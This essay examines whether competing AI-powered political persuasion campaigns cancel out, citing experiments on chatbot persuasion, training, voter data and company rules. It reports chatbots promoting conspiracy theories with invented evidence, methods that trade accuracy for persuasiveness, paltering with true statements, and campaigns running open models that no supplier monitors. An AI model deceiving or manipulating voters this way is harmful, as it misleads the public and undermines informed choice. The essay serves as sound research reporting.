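# Will competing AI-powered persuasion campaigns cancel each other out?

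## The argument that rival campaigns offset each other

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write political messages and hold conversations with voters, and experiments have shown that these conversations change some people's minds. Parties, candidates, advocacy groups and governments can all use them this way, and in a contested election at least two rivals may use them to persuade voters of opposing views. People often respond to fears about AI persuasion by arguing that each side gets a better tool, so the gains cancel and opinion stays roughly where it was.

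Researchers measure the persuasive effect of a message or conversation as the average change in people's attitudes compared with a control group, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Reach is the share of the audience that receives and attends to the message. The net effect is the change in average opinion from all campaigns combined, and campaigns offset each other when their opposing effects sum to about zero.

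### The premises and a simple model

The argument needs four premises:

1. The rivals have equally persuasive AI.
2. The AI works equally well for either side, whichever side has the facts in its favour.
3. Both sides reach the same people.
4. Opposing effects subtract, so that someone who hears both sides ends up near where they began.

If all four assumptions hold, it follows almost immediately that the campaigns offset each other. But each assumption is an empirical claim, and if one fails, one campaign usually has an advantage unless a second failure compensates for it. For example, the campaign with the weaker chatbot might reach more people.

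A stable polling average cannot show that rival campaigns have offset each other. Both campaigns may have moved people a good deal in opposite directions, or both may have moved almost nobody. If one side then stopped campaigning, opinion would shift at once in the first case and barely change in the second. The average can also stay the same while the public polarizes. Suppose every voter starts at 50 on an opinion scale, then half hear only side A and rise to 54, while the other half hear only side B and fall to 46. The average is still 50, but an 8-point gap has opened between two groups that used to agree.

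The basic arithmetic fits on one line:

*Net effect = (reach of A × effect of A) − (reach of B × effect of B)*

If campaigns A and B each reach 10% of voters and move those voters 4 points toward their own side, each shifts average opinion by 0.4 points and the two effects cancel, as the offsetting argument predicts. If A reaches 20% instead, it shifts average opinion by 0.8 points against B's 0.4, for a net gain of 0.4 points. If AI then doubles both campaigns' effect on the voters they reach, to 8 points, A contributes 1.6 points and B contributes 0.8, so A's net gain doubles to 0.8 points. An equal improvement in persuasiveness therefore leaves evenly matched campaigns tied but increases the advantage of a campaign that reaches more voters.

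The formula assumes that effects add up, so that an argument shifts a person's views by the same amount whether or not they have heard the reply. It also assumes that effects do not fade and that the order of the messages makes no difference. Political scientists tested versions of all these assumptions well before chatbots existed.

### Competing messages and weak campaigns

Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran the best-known experiments on competing frames. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes one consideration. For example, a hate group's request to hold a rally can be presented as a question of free speech or of public safety. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they randomly assigned people to read one side's frames, the other side's, or both, and varied how strong the frames were and how often they appeared. When two strong frames competed,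 opinion ended up close to that of people who had read neither. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one, even if the weak one was repeated. So people who hear both sides can end up near where they started, but this requires arguments of similar quality, not just similar volume.

Their later work, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), separated the competing messages in time. Most people gave more weight to the message they heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had formed a firm view after the first message tended to keep it. Two equally strong campaigns can therefore get unequal results through timing alone.

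Another body of research suggests that campaigns have little effect to offset. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on advertising and on campaign contact such as canvassing, calls and mail. Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in US general elections was zero. They did find effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but those effects faded. Vargiu and Nai (2025) cite this work in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* for what they call a realistic estimate, that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

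Larry Bartels argued in the early 1990s that campaigns with similar resources and skill will balance each other, so that much of their work has no visible effect. This is a strong objection to treating such results as proof of weakness when studies compare whole campaigns with election results. It is a weaker objection when the results come from field experiments, which randomly choose which voters one side contacts. The contacted and uncontacted voters experience the same rival campaign, so if effects simply add, comparing the two groups measures the full effect of one side's contact, however hard the other side is working. Balance can explain the zero effects only if the two sides' effects interact. For example, voters late in a campaign may have already heard everything, so that one more leaflet adds nothing. The success of early contact fits that explanation, although forgetting would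 explain the fading just as well. The field experiments show that one more contact does very little in a campaign already under way, but they don't show how far opinion would move if one side stopped campaigning altogether.

### Chatbots for rival candidates

The most direct evidence on whether AI works equally well for either side comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants first named the policy or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, and the conversation focused on it. In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers explain that they prompted the bot to increase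 support for its candidate, and to make that candidate's supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely. They gave the bot each person's stated preference in advance and instructed it to stay respectful and fact-based. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The team ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their countries' 2025 national elections.

The opposing bots in Canada and Poland had nearly equal effects. In Canada, the bot for Mark Carney moved people 4.55 points towards him, and the bot for Pierre Poilievre moved people 5.15 points towards him. In Poland, the shifts were 5.24 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 5.17 for Karol Nawrocki. Each figure is the change from before the conversation to after it, with a margin of error of roughly two points either way, so the differences between the sides are too small to be meaningful.

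American voters moved less. After the conversations, the group that had talked to the pro-Harris bot stood 2.88 points closer to Harris than the group that had talked to the pro-Trump bot. That gap combines the effects of both bots, so each moved voters about 1.4 points if they were equally strong. When people were asked how they would vote if the election were that day, the pro-Harris bot raised support for Harris by 2.13 percentage points and the pro-Trump bot raised support for Trump by 1.41, though the margins of error overlap.

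Press accounts disagree about a larger American figure, a shift of 3.9 points. Waldron (2026), in the Cornell University article *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters that far in conversations about policy, while the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points. The researchers likewise told their reviewers that the pro-Trump bot was no more effective than the pro-Harris bot and, if anything, less effective. Even if Waldron's figures are right, the difference is small across the electorate. If the two camps were the same size and each bot reached a tenth of the opposing camp, the net effect would be about 0.12 points in Harris's favour.

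Each participant in these experiments talked to only one side's chatbot before answering questions. The results therefore support the premise that the tool works for either side, but they don't test whether opposing effects subtract within one person. The design does demonstrate offsetting across people on a small scale. Waldron notes that the researchers randomized the direction of persuasion so that the experiments would not shift opinion overall. This works because random assignment gives both bots the same reach, which nothing guarantees in a real campaign. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper, add that real political settings are full of contrasting messages competing for attention, and that people can ignore a source.

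The "no decay" assumption can be checked against follow-up data. Lin and colleagues contacted 1,936 of the American participants again, on average 41 days later. They estimate that about a third of the shift in candidate preference remained, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later one. If everyone who failed to return had gone back to their old view, the figure would be a quarter. Comparing the two groups directly at follow-up gave a similar estimate (26% of the original gap), but the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. A third is therefore a reasonable but uncertain working figure. With that decay included in the model, timing matters. If A and B each reach 10% of voters and move them 4 points, but A does so a month before the vote and B the night before, A's effect on the voters it reached shrinks to about 1.4 points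 by polling day, and B comes out ahead by roughly a quarter of a point overall.

The bots also differed in accuracy. Lin and colleagues had another AI system, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, score the bots' statements for accuracy from 0 to 100. Statements for Trump scored 22.5 points lower than statements for Harris. The bots for Poilievre and Nawrocki also scored lower than their opponents' bots, by about 5 and 6 points. The researchers found no association between accuracy and persuasion, though they did not vary accuracy deliberately.

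The size of the effects depended heavily on the contest. The researchers suggest that Americans moved less because they already knew so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. They also suspect that the American bot's message was less clear because it had to both win opponents over and discourage them from voting. In a further experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, participants without extreme views ended up 22.7 points apart depending on whether their bot had argued for yes or no. This gap, measured in only 193 people, is nearly eight times the one in the presidential race. If this pattern is general, an imbalance between campaigns would hurt the weaker side most in contests that voters know little about.

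### Reach and the price of a persuaded voter

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk to the bot, but a campaign first has to get a voter's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) build their analysis around that difficulty in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They follow the political scientist John Zaller in splitting persuasion into two steps: a person must receive a message before they can accept it. Most laboratory work measures only acceptance.

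Two survey experiments, with 10,417 people in total, compared chatbots with ordinary campaign material. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the increases were 0.21 and 0.20 points. The other experiment compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements did slightly better on one measure and equally well on another. The chatbots ran on Claude models from late 2024 and early 2025, so the finding that they only match a good advertisement may not hold for current systems.

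Chen and colleagues then simulated the cost of reaching voters with each kind of message. They estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. If only one campaign adopts chatbots, it would persuade 1.35 to 2.1 times as many voters per dollar as its rival. If both adopt them, the ratio of voters they persuade would return to the ratio of their budgets, but the absolute gap would grow, as in the doubling example. A campaign with $2 million would persuade 10,000 more people than one with $1 million if both used traditional methods, and 13,500 to 20,800 more if both used chatbots.

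These calculations assume that a campaign can buy as many conversations as it likes, and at present it cannot. Chen and colleagues judge traditional methods much easier to scale, and conclude that chatbots do not yet have substantially greater potential for mass persuasion. Lin and colleagues told their reviewers that getting voters to engage at all would be a major challenge, particularly the opposing side's supporters, whose preferences shifted the most. This casts doubt on the premise that both sides reach the same people. If voters mostly choose chatbots that already agree with them, each campaign will mostly talk to its own supporters. In the American experiment, such conversations did little to change supporters' preferences but made them 2 to 3 points more likely to say they would vote.

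### Rivals who plan ahead

The simple model takes each side's effort as given. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, instead asks how much persuasion a ruling elite would choose to buy as AI makes it cheaper. In his model, the elite faces a yes-or-no policy choice in each period and needs majority support for the option it prefers, which can change between periods. It can pay to shift public support, but doubling the shift more than doubles the cost.

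When a single elite is in charge, it either leaves public opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, because a public near 50–50 is cheap to tip in either direction if the elite's wishes change. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". A made-up example shows why cheaper persuasion tools strengthen it. Suppose moving support by a share *x* costs 25*x*² and getting the policy is worth 1. In the last period, the elite will then pay for a shift of at most 20 percentage points, so it raises a policy with 35% support to 50% but gives up on one with 25%. If the cost falls by three quarters, the limit rises to 40 points, enough to bring even a policy with 15% support up to 50%.

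Kunievsky then adds a second elite that wants the opposite and alternates in power with the first. An evenly split public is still useful to the elite in power, but the rival can win it back cheaply when its turn comes. Each side therefore has a reason to push support well past a majority, into what he calls "semi-lock" regions, where reversing it would be expensive. This increases agreement among the public. Whether cheaper persuasion widens or narrows division depends on where opinion starts and on whether the incentive to keep the public split is stronger than the incentive to secure support against the rival.

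Competition in this model restrains each elite, but two equally equipped rivals can still move public opinion away from where it started. The result is theoretical, and "polarization" here means only an even split on one question, not how far apart the two halves are or how much they dislike each other. The elites in the model also take turns. Two campaigns that address the same voters in the same month are closer to what Chong and Druckman tested.

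## Whether rivals have equally persuasive AI

The argument that competing campaigns cancel each other out assumes that rivals have equally persuasive AI. A campaign could get ahead by renting a larger model, training a model to persuade, or giving its model better instructions or better data about voters. It could fall behind if it uses no AI or if its AI supplier restricts political use. These advantages vary widely in size, and one of the larger ones costs almost nothing.

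### Larger and newer models

For single written messages, a richer campaign mostly cannot buy a lead by using a larger model, because persuasiveness does not rise steadily with model size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found this in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US policy issues, then surveyed 25,982 Americans and compared the attitudes of people who had read a message with those of people who had not.

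*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that a message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 points. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the largest ones, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and model size is usually measured by how many there are.) According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the curve that best fits the results implies that a further tenfold increase, to 3 trillion parameters, might add less than one point.

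The likely reason is that small models sometimes wrote garbled or off-topic messages, which persuade nobody. After adjusting for these failures, the researchers found no reliable link between model size and persuasiveness. The largest models already wrote coherent, relevant messages every time, so making them larger could not improve them in this respect.

Model size matters somewhat more in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points to the 10.6 that a conversation with a leading model already achieves. If both campaigns reach 10% of voters, as in the simple model above, the side with the larger AI model gains 0.16 points of average opinion.

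Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) seem to contradict this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which concludes that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They tested seven leading models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. Conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. These figures count people who became supporters, so they can't be compared with average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

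Both results can hold because generations of models differ in more than size. Developers also change post-training, which is further training of a finished model to shape its behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues found that OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although they were about the same size. Conversation also leaves more room for improvement than a single message. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

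There is less evidence that general ability drives the increase. Chen and colleagues didn't test their new models alongside the older ones, but compared their results with an earlier experiment in which older chatbots were only as persuasive as campaign advertisements. More capable models weren't consistently more persuasive in their results either. Grok 4 had scored roughly twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a hard exam of expert knowledge, but it was the least persuasive model overall.

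Models from different suppliers differed widely in how persuasive they were. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 16.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 10.7. A campaign can close a gap like that by switching supplier, which is much easier than outspending a rival. Two campaigns using the same model might still get unequal results, because every model did better when arguing for the more liberal position. But the chatbots in that experiment always argued against the participant's existing view, so the liberal and conservative arguments went to different people, and one group may have been easier to persuade.

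### Training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues' conversation experiments also give the best evidence on how a campaign could make a given model more persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers used an AI fact-checker, which agreed well with professionals, to rate 466,769 of the models' claims.

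Their most effective training method used 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. They trained a second model on these to predict how persuasive a given reply would be at that point in a conversation. At each turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The more obvious method, training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, made no detectable difference.

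Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, achieved 7.3 points without the reply-picking method and 2.3 points more with it. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest gain from post-training was 51%. But commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, started at 9.8 points and gained only 0.6 from the method.

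Persuasion training therefore helps weaker models catch up more than it helps stronger ones pull ahead. The exception is training that only the developer can do, such as the change that gave GPT-4o its extra 3.5 points. A campaign with early or exclusive access to the more persuasive version would have had a real lead.

Better instructions are much cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight, including a basic one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective instruction told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction's 8.3. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values were less effective, and some were worse than the basic one. The researchers attribute the difference to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional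 claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion.

Models were also less accurate when they made more claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the fact-checker rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

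The best instruction for one model can be a poor one for another. Chen and colleagues gave the newer models they tested the same information instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. A campaign using GPT-5 that copied the published advice without testing it could have lost nearly half its effect.

A small campaign can therefore choose a good model and write good instructions for almost no money, but it may struggle to find out which combination works. Training a reply-picker is even harder. If participants earn £12 an hour and each conversation takes nine minutes, 56,283 conversations cost about £100,000 in pay alone, which a national party could easily afford but a town council candidate could not. A campaign also can't count on downloading the data. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) withhold nearly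 all the transcripts from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best mix of model, instructions, training and personal data shifts opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in their average condition. If two campaigns each reached 10% of voters, one with the best mix and the other with the average, average opinion would move 0.65 points toward the better-equipped side before any fading. About 30% of the claims made by that side's chatbot would be inaccurate.

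### What voter data is worth

Parties spend years building files on voters, which a rival cannot download. How much these files help a campaign persuade people depends on how much a chatbot gains from personalization, or fitting the message to what the campaign knows about the individual. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a system with personal data can always ignore it, so the question is how much the data helps.

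In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain from tailoring messages to individuals. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration or school teaching, with about 1,800 participants in each experiment. Participants read a generic message, read one written for their personal traits and beliefs, or had one of two kinds of conversation. Attitudes mostly moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

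Hackenburg and colleagues used a much larger sample and found a smaller benefit. Personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none of the methods they tried added more than a point.

The main evidence that personal information makes AI much more persuasive has recently weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political party. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the debates where the two differed. The paper originally reported that it also beat GPT-4 without the information, but an *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage is still large, but its range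 of uncertainty includes zero. Human debaters were not detectably more persuasive when they had the same information.

Exclusive voter data would then add about 0.43 points per conversation. For a campaign that reaches 10% of voters, that is an extra 0.04 points of average opinion, which a rival could match by reaching 10.5%. Even this may overstate the advantage of a party's file, because some of the methods used people's own written reasons for their views, which a chatbot can ask for. Voter data may help far more in deciding whom to contact, but the experiments cannot measure that because the researchers approached people without regard to how persuadable or politically useful they were.

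### A campaign without AI

The assumption that rivals are equally persuasive fails most clearly when one side has AI and the other relies on people. Hackenburg and colleagues measured that gap in four experiments in 2025 and 2026, with 18,978 text conversations. The humans had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most of the expert groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues, and had paid time to research them. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

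| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. They then made more factual claims, but were not detectably more persuasive.

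The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at roughly human length and speed. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of information it gives, with little sign of special skill at choosing words.

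Where messages have to be short, as in ordinary texting, a good human may persuade each voter about as well as a chatbot. A campaign without AI could also have volunteers paste in long prepared answers, which the experiments did not allow. Matching the number of conversations would be harder. At the median length of 14 minutes, 100,000 conversations would take human staff about 23,000 hours, while a chatbot can hold many at once.

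The gap in opinion shrinks over time. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. If each side reaches 10% of voters, the remaining lead of 1.5 points shifts average opinion by 0.15 points. A campaign that talks to voters in spring and then stops would have little advantage left from its AI by November.

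Fundraising may be different. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraising canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The difference was no longer detectable when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, but a charity or campaign keeps the money it has already collected. If the result extends to political donations, which the experiments didn't test, a side with AI could gain a lasting funding advantage even if its advantage in persuasion is brief.

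### Company rules and open models

Even rivals with equal budgets depend on the companies that supply the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will generate arguments for.

Until April 2025, OpenAI treated persuasion as a danger to measure before releasing a model. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which abilities the company tracks for severe risks, listed persuasion alongside biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI then removed it, reserving the list for abilities that could cause severe, measurable and hard-to-reverse harm of a new kind. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Critics, including the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, said it was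 a mistake to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive.

Others moved in the opposite direction. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published in July 2025 and which OpenAI signed, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess in their most advanced models. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its own safety framework, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. These provisions concern severe, large-scale harm, so they are unlikely to stop a candidate from using an ordinary campaign chatbot. The companies' terms of use are more likely to restrict that.

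Candidates do not seem much deterred by those terms. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 election cycle, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). A subscription does not prove a breach, since a campaign could use ChatGPT only for tasks such as scheduling. But campaigns have also tried AI texting to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Many candidates have not spoken publicly about the AI tools they use, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026).

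Enforcement depends mainly on the companies noticing violations, because the models themselves rarely refuse. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models argued the assigned side of a political question in nearly every conversation, and the researchers describe a single refusal. Parks reports in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (2026) that OpenAI set up the "war room" in October 2026 to catch uses that break its terms. Rules enforced this way hinder campaigns that take care to follow them more than campaigns that don't.

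Open-weight models limit how much influence a campaign loses when it can't use a commercial model. A campaign that obeys the rules, or that a company has banned, can run a downloaded model that no supplier monitors. In the 2025 conversation experiments, a small open model with persuasion training moved people about 9 points, and the most persuasive commercial model moved them 11.8. If each side reached 10% of people, a campaign that lost access to the commercial model but could afford to train the small one would move average opinion about 0.3 points less. Without the training, the small model moved people about 6 points, so the campaign would move average opinion nearly 0.6 points less.

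## Whether the contest favours truth or falsehood

Two campaigns with the same model, budget and audience could still get unequal results if only one of them has the facts on its side. An AI has a truth advantage if, other things equal, it is more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones. Equal effort by both campaigns would then move opinion towards the truth instead of leaving it in place. If false claims were more persuasive, opinion would move away from the truth.

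The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a well-known case for a truth advantage in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He called emotional appeals and documentaries symmetric weapons, because they work equally well for whoever uses them. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, people go on smoking as much as before. He argued that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, because under good conditions whoever is right can present stronger evidence. Those conditions require both people to want the conversation, respect each other, keep to the subject and have no audience to impress, and he thought American politics almost never met them.

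Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AIs argue in front of a human judge as a way to supervise systems that know more than people do. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one of their examples, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. The honest debater points to the cat's green eye. The liar, who says the animal is a dog, calls the green a blade of grass. But a blade of grass would show more green above or below that spot, and the honest debater can reveal a pixel there that isn't green. The liar has to make each lie fit the surrounding facts, and the honest debater can challenge it where it fits worst.

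Irving and colleagues tested their claim only on a toy problem, in which a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time on its own and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels. But the lying debater had to commit to one false answer in advance, and did much better when free to change it, as campaigns are. They also worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and said that only experiments could settle whether their claim holds for human judges.

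The argument that falsehood has the advantage is that liars can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, while honest persuaders can use only the evidence that exists. A chatbot can describe a made-up study as fluently as a real one, and few people interrupt a conversation to look it up.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Much of the hope that the contest favours truth comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker reviewed a set of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

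The chatbot's effect seems to have come mostly from the facts it presented. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two later experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed possible causes one at a time. The chatbot stayed about as effective when participants knew its purpose was to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation. Its effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

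In all these experiments the chatbot argued for the truth, so they can't show whether it would have done worse arguing for a falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that made this comparison, with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue against it ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false.

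The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Debunking lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 0–100 scale and bunking raised it by 13.6, too small a difference to show that either worked better. Results were similar for the standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place. Debunking lowered belief by 12.9 points and bunking raised it by 11.9. Participants rated the bunking chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's, and said it gave them more new information.

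The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first study, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while bunking moved only 7% that far. Bunking more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it.

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but bunking now raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, bunking had about 64% of its earlier effect. By rough arithmetic, these two changes each account for about half of the drop in bunking's average effect.

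A campaign that wants to lie won't give its chatbot that instruction, so the limit would have to come from the company that supplies the model. The fourth study shows how much suppliers differ. The researchers gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence and told them to promote the theory:

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Claims rated false |
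|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people believed it less afterwards. Whether truth or falsehood did better varied among the other three models. Debunking moved people's belief by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini. Suppose an honest and a dishonest campaign each reach 10% of the public. Average belief would move 0.6 points towards the falsehood if both used Claude, and 0.9 points towards the truth if both used Gemini.

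*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also found little sign of a general truth advantage. The study used questions about science, logic and probability with definite right answers. Participants discussed five of them with an AI adviser that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

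Politics rarely provides that kind of feedback. A voter who hears that a tax cut will pay for itself may wait years for evidence, and even then economists may disagree about what caused the result.

AI may also help dishonest persuaders more than honest ones when it replaces human persuaders. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 both beat paid humans at steering people towards wrong answers, but only Claude beat them at steering people towards right ones.

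### Corrections and sharing

After the bunking conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and had another chatbot rebut its false claims. In the first study, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Bunking raised that to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

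This experiment directly tests whether opposing effects subtract within one person. If they did, a 13.6-point push for the theory followed by a 12.1-point push against it would leave people 1.5 points above their starting level, but they ended well below it. However, the correction came immediately, and the researchers who had arranged the deception admitted to it. A rival campaign would have neither advantage. It can accuse its opponent of lying, but voters will treat that as one more claim from an interested party.

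Debunking also had much more effect than bunking on what people were willing to share. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to publish it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. Bunking by Claude and Grok raised the share who would publish a supporting post by less than 9 points, a change that could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation.

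If people act as they said they would, debunking would also gain influence through sharing. People who hear the truthful chatbot would pass its message on more often, so it would reach more people at no extra cost.

### Misleading with true statements

Bunking still raised belief by 4.6 points when the model had to be accurate, and most of its claims had been accurate even without that rule. In the standard GPT-4o study, the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. A chatbot can evidently promote a false conclusion with mostly true statements.

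Persuaders can mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. They can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true claims side by side so that they imply something false. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that a town installed new voting machines, that the machines' maker had donated to the mayor, and that the mayor won by a surprising margin. All three statements could be true, yet the voter may conclude that the mayor stole the election. A fact-checker who examines the statements one by one will pass them all, even though the chatbot left out something the voter needs to know, that a hand count matched the machines' total.

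True but misleading statements can do more harm than lies because more people see them. MIT Sloan (2024) describes research by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand on Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false discouraged vaccination more per view, but far more people saw unflagged, misleading posts, such as a news story about a healthy doctor who died after a vaccination. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, says that unflagged sceptical posts reduced people's intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per user overall, 46 times the 0.05-point reduction from flagged posts.

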